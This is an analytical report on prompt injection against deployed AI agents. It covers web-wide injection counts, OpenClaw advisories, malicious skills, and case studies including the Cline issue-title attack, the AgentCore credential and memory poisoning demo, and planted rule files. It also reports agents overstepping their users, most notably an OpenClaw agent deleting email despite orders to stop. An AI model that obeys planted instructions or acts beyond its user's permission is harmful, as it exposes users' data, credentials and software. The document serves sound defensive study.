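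The disagreement is partly about what kind of attacker to expect. The best browser products now seem well protected against someone who copies a known text onto a web page and hopes that an agent reads it. For an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it for weeks, the nearest available comparison is the coding results, where the success rate rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent when the attacker improved. Auto mode might resist such an attacker better than the probes did, because an attack has to get past two filters, but testers would need to let the stronger attacker train against auto mode itself to find out.

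## Measurements of deployed systems and the open web

Measuring how often agents encounter planted text in ordinary use requires data from outside the laboratory. Published figures on deployed agents measure four different things. Exposure means that an agent can read text an outsider controls, or that an outsider can reach the agent directly. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An attempt is text or an add-on that somebody has put where an agent may find it, in order to steer the agent. Successful harm means that an agent obeyed the attacker and somebody lost data, money or working software as a result. An attempt does no harm if no agent opens the malicious page, and an agent can do serious harm through software with no known vulnerability. Most published counts cover vulnerabilities and attempts.

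### Injected text on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for injection attempts. They processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers removed the matches that only discussed prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles. They judged many matches in groups and accepted all those in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before a page.

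That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would find a page with an injection about every four months, but a million such agents would together find about 8,000 a day.

Agents don't pick pages at random, so the share of web pages containing injections could overstate or understate how often agents encounter them. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, where agents probably do much of their reading. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in which attackers raised their sites' search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them.

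The study's headline total of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 that the researchers found by searching for suspicious phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected machines. These cases help to describe what injections look like, but they cannot be used to calculate how common injections are. Some later accounts divide all 15,387 by the 1.2 billion addresses, which overstates the rate by about 27 per cent.

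Site operators placed 9,731 (80.6 per cent) of the injections in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites. Another 2,124 were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 (1.8 per cent) were in comments and similar posts, where a stranger plants text on a site that the agent may have reason to trust. An operator can add the same line to every page of a site, and the affected hosts averaged 34 affected pages each.

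Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by their apparent aim. Some have more than one:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
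| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this comes from website owners trying to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to spoil what the crawlers collect. The most common template is a request for random numbers. The injections most relevant to an agent with broad permissions are the 13 meant to steal data and 157 in the first row that contained commands, such as one to delete a database. They appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from the Common Crawl sample, that would be about one page in 8 million.

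About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to human visitors. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which many agents would never read either, because their browsing tools pass on only the page itself.

To find out how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages. Of the pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection at that time, as did 93.1 per cent of those with a copy from three months earlier. These figures overstate how long injections last, because a snapshot is more likely to catch one that stays up for years than one that lasts a week. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements (34 per cent) had gone.

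They also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page that contained the injection and supplied the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs when the page arrived as plain text, 1.1 per cent when it arrived as HTML or as a structured snapshot, and 0.2 per cent when they received the server's complete response. Part of this difference is misleading because HTML and complete responses were often too long for the model, and 20 to 26 per cent of those runs ended in an error.

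Closed-source models complied in 5 of 800 runs (0.6 per cent) and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2 per cent). In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. These rates are far below most laboratory rates, probably because the texts were crude and weren't addressed to a particular agent. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often an injection would have led to a harmful action.

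Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses text that is disguised, translated or inside an image, and a site could show its malicious version only to AI agents. Common Crawl also leaves out email, private documents and most pages behind a login, where an office agent may do much of its work.

### Detection counts from security companies

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It matched phrases first, then had its Gemini model and human reviewers check the matches. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, typically teaching material about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, many of which looked like experiments by individual site owners.

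The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, and a 32 per cent rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance. Even a much larger count might reflect a change at only a few sites, since one operator can put the same text on hundreds of pages.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published figures from its own monitoring in March 2026. It classed 28.6 per cent of injections as attempts to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 per cent as attempts to destroy data. The second share is far higher than the Common Crawl study would suggest, since only about 1 per cent of the injections in that study contained commands of any kind. The two teams used different categories and data, so both figures may be right. But Unit 42 does not give the total number of injections, so 14.2 per cent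 could mean a dozen cases or thousands. Its most prominent example is a scam page with 24 separate attempts to get approval from an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, shows the steepest rise. The company's detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1 per cent of observed prompts in May, while its detection rate for short ones stayed roughly level. The company reasons that long prompts often contain web pages, documents and tool outputs, so the rise fits an increase in indirect injection.

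That is plausible, but the figure counts how often a detector raised an alarm, and the report gives no error rate. In the Common Crawl study, reviewers rejected 57 per cent of the matches in the main sample. Longer prompts also contain more text that a detector could wrongly flag. If the chance of a false alarm is the same for each paragraph, false alarms will increase as prompts get longer, even if nobody plants anything. New customers or an updated detector could also have changed the rate. The report does not give the number of prompts or customers, or make clear whether the 1 per cent is a share of all prompts or only of long ones.

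Check Point Research's report also gives a smaller but firmer number: ten verified cases of injections aimed at fraud, data destruction or the theft of access keys. They come from the security company Forcepoint, which published its findings in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These cases are also attempts, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

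Commercial interest affects these figures mainly through what companies choose to publish. Check Point and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks, so they have more reason to announce a fivefold rise than a level trend. Check Point's data contained both, and the rise became the headline. The two companies' customers also chose to buy protection, and they may use AI more or attract more attackers than other organisations do, so a count that is accurate for those customers may be a poor estimate for everyone else.

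Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that carried hidden instructions. When a user clicked the link, the assistant saved a note in its memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies wanted better recommendations and weren't trying to break into anything. But Pulipaka and colleagues tested the same method in the laboratory, and it bears directly on cascades because a false memory saved in one session can affect a later one. Check Point says the practice is happening at scale but doesn't report how many users clicked or how many later answers changed.

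### The 470 advisories against OpenClaw

A security advisory is a public notice of a software flaw, so a count of advisories measures vulnerabilities. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, studied the 470 advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted them by the part of the system affected:

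| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other components | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
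| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The 11 context-window advisories may understate the problem of prompt injection in OpenClaw, because an advisory records a flaw that developers can repair, and prompt injection usually works without one. As in the confused deputy problem, every component can work as designed while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore describe injection as operating above the rules. The software that enforces the rules receives an ordinary tool call and has no information about why the model made it.

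In four of the context-window advisories, outsiders' text reached the model through a route that the developers had treated as harmless, such as the details of a Slack channel or the headers in an error log. Developers can close such a route or clean the text that passes through it, but they can't patch the broader exposure that comes from an agent reading web pages.

Each advisory also counts once, whether attackers use the flaw a million times or never. The fact that only one advisory concerns communication between agents is especially weak evidence that such communication is safe, because in the experiments on spread, text passed from one agent to the next without any software flaw.

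The totals also depend on where people looked and how they divided up what they found. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. Thirteen early advisories recorded the same mistake in different chat connections, which identified permitted senders by a name that anyone could adopt. Many of the command-rule advisories also share a cause. OpenClaw tried to judge a command from its wording, and people can write the same command in many ways. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public trackers listed just over 100 advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026, and that security vendors' totals were larger because they grouped the records differently.

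The command rules and the sandbox may matter more for cascades than the context window, because they are supposed to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. Together they account for 116 advisories, about a quarter of the total, so an owner who relied on either in early 2026 had less protection than it seemed.

### What OpenClaw's users and developers report

Advisories come mostly from people who look for flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what users and developers noticed. It draws on more than 25,000 posts written in 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, and on 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might describe a security concern, and human reviewers kept 162 of them, about 0.6 per cent of all the posts. The reviewers kept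 180 of the GitHub issues.

They then labelled each report with the software weaknesses it gave evidence of, assigning 521 labels in total. Access control accounted for 184 (35.3 per cent), exposure of sensitive data for 96 (18.4 per cent) and injection for 87 (16.7 per cent). The injection figure is a share of labels, not of users, posts or attacks. Reddit posts received about two labels each, and GitHub issues about one. The injection category includes both prompt injection, which came up more on Reddit, and ordinary failures to check input, which were more typical of the GitHub issues.

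Many of the reports describe hypothetical problems. The post that gave the paper its title, for example, warns of what a malicious email could do. Another post describes an agent that actually sent messages on Discord and Instagram without its owner's permission, but the owner mentions no attacker. Akhond and colleagues treated all the reports as concerns and did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses.

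Public forums probably miss the most successful attacks. In Gray Swan's competition, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final message gave the user no sign of them, and users can't report attacks they don't notice. Companies also have little reason to describe their security problems on Reddit.

The filtering may have missed some posts too. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but a sample that size still allows for up to 1.5 per cent of the rejected posts to be relevant (with 95 per cent confidence). If both models rejected 20,000 posts, the filtering could have missed as many as 300 relevant ones, nearly twice the number in the study.

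### Malicious add-ons and weak MCP servers

OpenClaw's users can install add-ons called skills from the ClawHub marketplace. OpenClaw loads each skill's instruction file into the context window, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that the software doesn't distinguish this text from its operator's instructions. Publishing a malicious skill counts as an attempt under the four-way distinction, and installing one puts the attacker's text into the agent's context as trusted text.

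Li, Shu and colleagues report that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in its first audit, about 12 per cent. The count rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened, but they give no matching total for the marketplace. The share would be 41 per cent if the total were still 2,857, and lower if the wider investigation covered more skills.

Twelve per cent of skills on ClawHub were malicious, so a skill picked at random was about 15,000 times as likely to be malicious as a random page in the Common Crawl sample was to contain an injection. Skills were also the most effective route in the worm experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But people don't install skills at random, and the 12 per cent is a share of listings, not installations. Li, Shu and colleagues link the malicious skills to a coordinated campaign, so the count may reflect a few prolific attackers. Some malicious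 skills also target the person more than the model. In one that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, the agent's role was to pass on instructions for installing malware.

Check Point Research reports security weaknesses in 40 per cent of 10,000 MCP servers reviewed. Check Point (2026) had already published this figure in a January press release, so it isn't a new measurement from July. The release credits the work to Lakera, a company Check Point owns. The report doesn't define a weakness or explain how Lakera chose the servers. A missing password check and a deliberately poisoned tool description might count equally, although only the second is an attempted attack. The figure also gives a server with no users the same weight as one with a million, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent connects to a weak server.

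The same report also includes a count with a tighter definition, which gives a much smaller number. Claude Code saves the commands a developer has approved in a settings file, and developers sometimes publish this file with their code by accident. Check Point's researchers found it in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages (0.9 per cent). About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials, which is roughly 33 packages, or one in 1,400 of the total. Anyone who downloads one of these packages also gets the credentials, so this kind of exposure could spread an attack to other machines. The report gives no figure for how many of the credentials were misused.

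## Documented incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

Evidence of what happened to people whose agents obeyed an attacker comes from individual cases, not from counts of flaws or planted texts. Some of these cases are attacks by outsiders on agents in real use, but many are demonstrations in which researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves. A demonstration proves that an attack can work under the researchers' conditions, but it has no victims and doesn't show that a criminal has ever tried it.

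### From a bug report to an unauthorised release

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers also use in their code editors. This case involved the longest chain of events of those described here, and it reached ordinary users. *Clinejection* (2026) is an account by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw behind it.

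On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to sort the bug reports filed on the project's GitHub page. Each new report started a job that ran Claude Opus 4.5 with several tools, including a shell. The job pasted the report's title straight into the agent's prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could write part of the prompt by filing a report.

The developers had limited the agent's GitHub login to reading the code and editing bug reports, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models. However, GitHub also gives every job on a project's main branch access to a shared cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download the same software again. Another job, which published a test version of Cline every night, loaded software from that cache while holding the publishing credentials. An attacker who ran code through the sorting agent could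 put altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them.

The nightly job's credentials could also publish official releases, because the registries that distribute Cline tie credentials to a publisher or a package and don't separate test versions from official ones. Write access to the cache therefore opened a route to the release credentials, but the developers' list of the agent's tools and rights didn't include that access. Someone who checked only that list and the agent's GitHub login would have missed the route.

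Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He received only a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within about half an hour of publication.

Someone else had targeted the agent before Khan published his article. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes searching a public archive of GitHub activity and recovering a deleted bug report whose title contained instructions for the agent. The report was dated 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, and the wording came from tests Khan had run on his own publicly visible copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's article. The vulnerable agent no longer existed by then, but the attacker used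 a credential that had leaked earlier.

The public evidence is better for some links in the chain than for others:

| Link in the chain | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions reach the agent | Archived bug report of 28 January |
| The agent runs the attacker's code | Khan's tests on a copy of the project |
| The code alters the shared cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job, 31 January to 3 February |
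| The nightly job gives up its credentials | Anonymous email of 10 February from someone claiming to hold them; use of one on 17 February |
| An outsider publishes a release | Cline's advisory and post-mortem |
| Users install the release | Download counts |

The second link is the weakest because Bargury couldn't recover the script that the attacker's package fetched, and Khan calls the sorting agent only the most obvious route. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if somebody had copied Khan's injection into a real bug report and a different intruder had tampered with the cache three days later by other means.

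In Khan's tests, Opus 4.5 installed the attacker's package every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. Yet the same model resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's public competition. The difference is probably largely due to where the attack text appeared. Competitors had to put theirs in a tool's result, which developers train models to distrust. Cline's job put the stranger's title in the prompt, alongside the real instructions, and the request looked like a routine step before starting work. Good benchmark results offer little protection if the software around the model presents an outsider's words as the user's.

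Only the first step of the attack depended on fooling a model. The later steps used a cache and a publishing token, which work the same way for whoever uses them. Khan points out that security specialists already knew all the later techniques, and that the agent provided an easy way in. In the worm experiments on OpenClaw, by contrast, the worm had to fool every new agent, and it often failed. For an attacker, a chain that moves quickly from the agent to ordinary software may therefore be more reliable than one that runs from agent to agent.

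### The credential that stayed active

Removing the agent closed the entry point but didn't revoke the credentials that had already leaked. Cline started replacing them the same day, but its *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line program, and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

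On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email claiming to have working credentials for npm and for one of the registries that distribute the editor extension. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that an audit of every release since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised. The audit may well have been correct, but nobody can tell from past releases who has a copy of a token. One token still worked, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0.

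Cline had also told Khan that its official release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could publish to npm without going through that process. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, noticed that a user account had published version 2.3.0 by hand and that the release lacked the usual cryptographic record of where its code came from. Its monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, according to a StepSecurity report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline's corrected version came out more than seven and a half hours later.

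Cline has since revoked the token and stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared cache. GitHub now confirms the identity of each release job to npm, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

### How much harm the Cline release did

The only change in the unauthorised version was one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it is an agent with broad permissions and was installed without the user's consent. Cline found no evidence that the incident exposed users' data, and its editor extensions were unaffected.

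OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public copy of Cline's security advisory, lists the severity as low. Bargury objects that a breach like this is of the highest severity. The low rating fits what the release did to users but understates the access used to publish it, since anyone with the same token could have published a program that stole passwords.

StepSecurity's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. That is about normal for the program, which Socket, another security company, put at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a compromised machine, but automated build systems and security scanners also download packages, and a developer may install the same version twice. Microsoft's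 threat researchers observed only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of affected developers is unknown but probably below 4,000.

In Khan's much larger worst case, a malicious update to Cline's editor extension would have reached everyone who had automatic updates turned on. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations. Nobody published such an update. If the anonymous email was truthful, its sender had a credential for one of the extension's registries, but there is no other evidence of this.

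Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. A day earlier, the same GitHub account had attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up to invite such attempts. The harmless payload also fits this theory. The intruder's decision to publish the altered program to real users weeks after getting in fits less well, because emailing Cline proof of the stolen token would have made the same point. The harm was small because the intruder chose a mild payload, and none of Cline's safeguards would have prevented a worse one.

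### A planted instruction file in a Downloads folder

A second attack reached a real customer but apparently did no damage. Many coding agents load a rule file called AGENTS.md from the folder they work in. On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder (Marc David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026). The file contained instructions for coding agents to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the code ran.

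The attack relied on two ordinary permissions, one to load instructions from the current folder and one to install software. Combining them is especially risky in the Downloads folder, where most files come from other people. In Forever Security's own tests, similar files took over both Codex and Claude Code, which is unsurprising given the AIShellJack experiments with malicious rule files. Marc David advises people never to start an agent in a folder they don't control and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. This is good advice, but it relies on users to remember which folder they are in.

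Forever Security couldn't find out how the file got there. It might have been aimed at this customer, part of a wide campaign, or left over from somebody's experiment, and the risk to everyone else would be very different in each case. The account also comes from the company that takes credit for stopping the attack. It is evidence of little beyond the fact that a file of this kind has turned up on a working computer.

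### One role for every agent in a cloud account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, AWS. On 8 October 2026, the security company Zenity published *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), which describes an attack that started with one AgentCore agent and reached all the others in the same account and region.

Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine. An internal service gives it temporary credentials for its role, which defines the actions AWS allows it to take. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent and asked it to fetch those credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. This was a direct injection because the researchers typed the request themselves. An attacker would have needed an agent open to the public, such as a customer-service assistant.

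The separate virtual machines offered little protection because the default role's permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the region. With the stolen credentials, the researchers could download other agents' source code, read their users' private conversations, retrieve stored keys for outside services and call internal agents that were not meant to be public. If the compromised agent had had its own narrow role, its credentials would have exposed only that agent's resources.

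The researchers also wrote to the long-term memory of other agents. Their entries told these agents to consult a page under the attacker's control before every answer and to follow the instructions there. Unlike stolen credentials of this type, which expire after some hours, the memory entries do not expire. The attacker could also issue new instructions at any time by changing the page, without editing the memory again. This is closer to the cascades in the laboratory experiments than the Cline case is, because the later agents are themselves deceived, but it was still a demonstration on agents that the researchers chose.

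Zenity told AWS about the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked it on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had narrowed the role considerably, and it no longer allowed access to other agents, private conversations or the main store of secrets.

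AWS denies that this was a vulnerability and calls the behaviour "expected and documented". AWS does state in its documentation that AgentCore's default roles are meant for development and testing, a warning it added when Unit 42 reported that attackers could use the roles to reach other agents' memories. But people who don't read the documentation still get the default roles, and a warning doesn't limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. AWS eventually reduced the role's permissions, which was more useful than the warning.

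### Demonstrations on browsers and coding agents

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude work in a user's logged-in accounts. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that other extensions could exploit it. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Claude for Chrome started any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension could therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

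In this demonstration, the model followed a prompt from its own developer, not text planted by the attacker. The flaw was in the ordinary software that decided when to send that prompt. The case still fits the confused-deputy pattern, because one extension used authority that the user had given to another. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent reads the accounts silently. The victim must first install the malicious extension, so this attack is harder for a stranger to carry out than one that starts with an email or a bug report.

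In July, the press reported two other demonstrations involving coding agents. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could steer an agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions. The attacker would need no access to that data. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) covers a demonstration on Claude Code by Mozilla's 0DIN team. The team started from a code repository that looked clean, so a developer who inspects such a repository before running an agent in it may find nothing wrong. The risks included remote control of the developer's machine and the loss of credentials.

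Some disclosed flaws in agents do not involve deceiving a model. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces can pin a plugin to a reviewed version. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that none of the four agents verified that the installed code matched that version. An attacker could run code on the developer's machine, much as in the Cline case, but a filter that looks for injected instructions would have nothing to detect. A tally of prompt-injection incidents that includes such flaws will be too high.

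### Accidents without an attacker

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting messages anyway and continued despite her orders to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it.

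The incident did not involve an attacker. The same setup had worked for weeks on a much smaller test inbox. Her instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the software condensed the conversation to fit the larger inbox into the context window, leaving the model to carry out a task that involved deleting some of the email.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because her question put the rule back into the context window. With both the rule and a record of its deletions in context, a model may well apologise whether or not the rule was there when it deleted the messages.

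Accidents can also recur across sessions. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords, and leaked working passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The harm from such a leak depends on where the passwords went, since a chat log that three colleagues can read exposes them to fewer people than a public website does.

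Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University tested AI agents in controlled conditions. The agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of several thousand runs, according to SmarterArticles.

Accidents and attacks call for partly different remedies. A filter for injected instructions would not have helped Yue, because no one had injected any. A harness that required her to click a button before any message was deleted would have protected her mail from both the agent's mistake and an attacker's instructions.

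Models sometimes invent package names or pick the wrong package, so if Forever Security had not found the planted file, its customer might have mistaken the attack for an accident. An owner can also make the reverse mistake and blame a hacker when an agent does something destructive by accident. To tell an attack from an accident, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it acted, as well as what it did.

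### Missing denominators and missing cases

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such attacks succeed, because nobody has counted how many projects let an agent with shell access read bug reports from strangers, or how many injected reports such agents have ignored. Cline's setup was probably not unique, since Khan notes that the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same misconfiguration.

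Counting news articles about agent attacks would overstate the number of incidents several times over. The AI Incident Database groups five reports under its entry for the Cline compromise, two of them from Cline itself, and all five concern one release on one day.

The cases that become public are also unusual, and open-source developer tools are likely to be over-represented among them. Investigators could reconstruct the Cline attack because the bug report, the job's settings and the failed nightly runs were all visible to outsiders, and an archive had kept what the intruder deleted. Outsiders would have had no such records if the attack had happened inside a bank. The intruder also drew attention by installing a well-known program on users' machines. Quietly copying a few files would have been harder to notice.

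Demonstrations are also a biased sample, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom report the products they tried and failed to break.

Accounts of these incidents often become exaggerated by the time they reach a headline. Cornelißen writes in the German title of an article that one prompt reached all AWS agents, but limits this in the text to AgentCore agents in a single account and region. Snyk reports that OpenClaw was installed on every developer machine that updated, though nobody has checked each machine. The original disclosures are usually more careful. Khan, for example, described what a malicious update would do if somebody published it.

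Official reassurances also warrant caution. Cline said on 11 February that it had replaced every credential, but it had missed one and found out only after somebody used it. A finding of "no evidence" of harm is only as reliable as the records behind it. With complete logs it can come close to proof, but many owners of agents don't keep a full record of what their agent read, ran and sent.

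## What the surveys say about frequency and severity

Several surveys appeared in the first half of 2026, but none supports a single figure for how often attacks on agents succeed. They mostly count papers, techniques or benchmarks. Agent benchmarks produce conflicting attack success rates, and individual incidents produce no rates.

### Five surveys and a ranked list

Maloyan and Namiot's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (January 2026) combines findings from 78 studies. A February review by Wang and colleagues covers a different set of 78 papers, 37 of which describe attacks. Two broader surveys followed in March. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 papers, while *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) grades the evidence in a much smaller set. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung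 and colleagues, May 2026) reviews the benchmarks used to test agent safety.

| Survey | Period covered | Size | What it includes | What it counts | Tests of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | 2021 to 2026 | 78 studies | Work relevant to coding assistants | Attack techniques and defences | No, combines published results |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 20 October 2025 | 78 papers, 37 on attacks | Prompt injection, including attacks on models without tools; no jailbreaking | Papers, by method of attack or defence | Yes, of 8 defences |
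| Kim and colleagues | 2023 to October 2025 | 128 papers | Agents only, with leading conferences preferred | 51 attack methods, 60 defence methods | Case studies |
| Dehghantanha | 2023 to 2025 | 14 peer-reviewed papers, 5 preprints, 3 standards documents, some blogs | Systems with tools, retrieval or autonomy; no anecdotes | Evidence, graded A to D | No, proposes measures |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2026 | 40 benchmarks, 5 related works | Reproducible safety tests of agents that act | Benchmarks, by risk and method | Yes, 12 models on 4 benchmarks |
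| OWASP's list for agentic applications | – | 10 risks | Risks chosen by expert judgement | Nothing; it ranks | No |

A count of papers measures what researchers find interesting or easy to study, and attackers may have different priorities. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 aim to change what the model or agent does, 4 to extract private data and only 2 to stop it working. On public web pages, Khodayari and colleagues found that the most common aim was to disrupt AI systems, which is closest to stopping the model or agent from working.

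Agreement between the surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on the same studies. AgentDojo, for example, appears in both Maloyan and Namiot's reference list and Li, Fung and colleagues' catalogue. Two of the literature searches ended in October 2025, before nearly all the models in the recent system cards came out.

Dehghantanha is the only one of the five to grade each source. Peer-reviewed work gets an A if it comes with materials that let others check it and a B if it doesn't, preprints get a C, and industry reports a D. The evidence for attacks through tools and retrieved documents is mostly A or B, while the evidence for defences against attacks that spread between agents or persist over an agent's lifetime is mostly C. The grades describe how a result was published more than how good it is, since a careful preprint gets a C and a weak conference paper a B,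 but they do show that the defences most relevant to cascades have had the least scrutiny.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first and cascading failures eighth. The order reflects its contributors' judgement, so eighth place doesn't mean that cascades are rare or mild. OWASP's older list for language-model applications has no entry for cascades, and when Dehghantanha matched attacks to that list, he placed those that spread between agents under the disclosure of sensitive information.

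### Where the 85 per cent comes from

Maloyan and Namiot report in their abstract that attack success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85 per cent when the attacker adapts. The rates in the review's table of defences under adaptive attack range from 78 to 93 per cent, so the abstract's claim can't be true of every defence listed, though it may be true of most of them or of their average.

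The general point is sound and agrees with the work of Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks. But the figure applies only to attackers who adapt, so it isn't the chance that a coding assistant will obey an instruction someone has left in a file.

The 85 per cent figure must come from fewer than 78 studies, because the reference list includes product documentation and studies of how models memorise their training data, neither of which could measure how often adaptive attacks beat a defence. A reader who sees "78 studies" next to "85 per cent" could easily assume that all 78 measured this.

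The review's conclusion includes a second 85 per cent figure, which is the share of attack types that compromised at least one major platform in MCPSecBench, a benchmark the review cites. The conclusion also reports that adaptive attacks bypass more than 90 per cent of published defences.

These three percentages are shares of different things (attempts, types of attack, and defences), so they can differ greatly for the same results. If ten defences each let through 20 per cent of attacks, an attacker has a success rate of 20 per cent but has bypassed 100 per cent of the defences.

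A smaller problem is that the review's abstract lists 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its list of contributions gives different totals for both. The review also uses a figure of 73 per cent of platforms. This can't be a share of the three products whose vulnerability ratings it explains (Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot), or of the three that MCPSecBench tested, because the smallest group that can produce a share rounding to 73 per cent is 11 (8 out of 11 is 72.7). The ratings are based largely on product features, such as whether the assistant asks before it runs a command, rather than on a common test.

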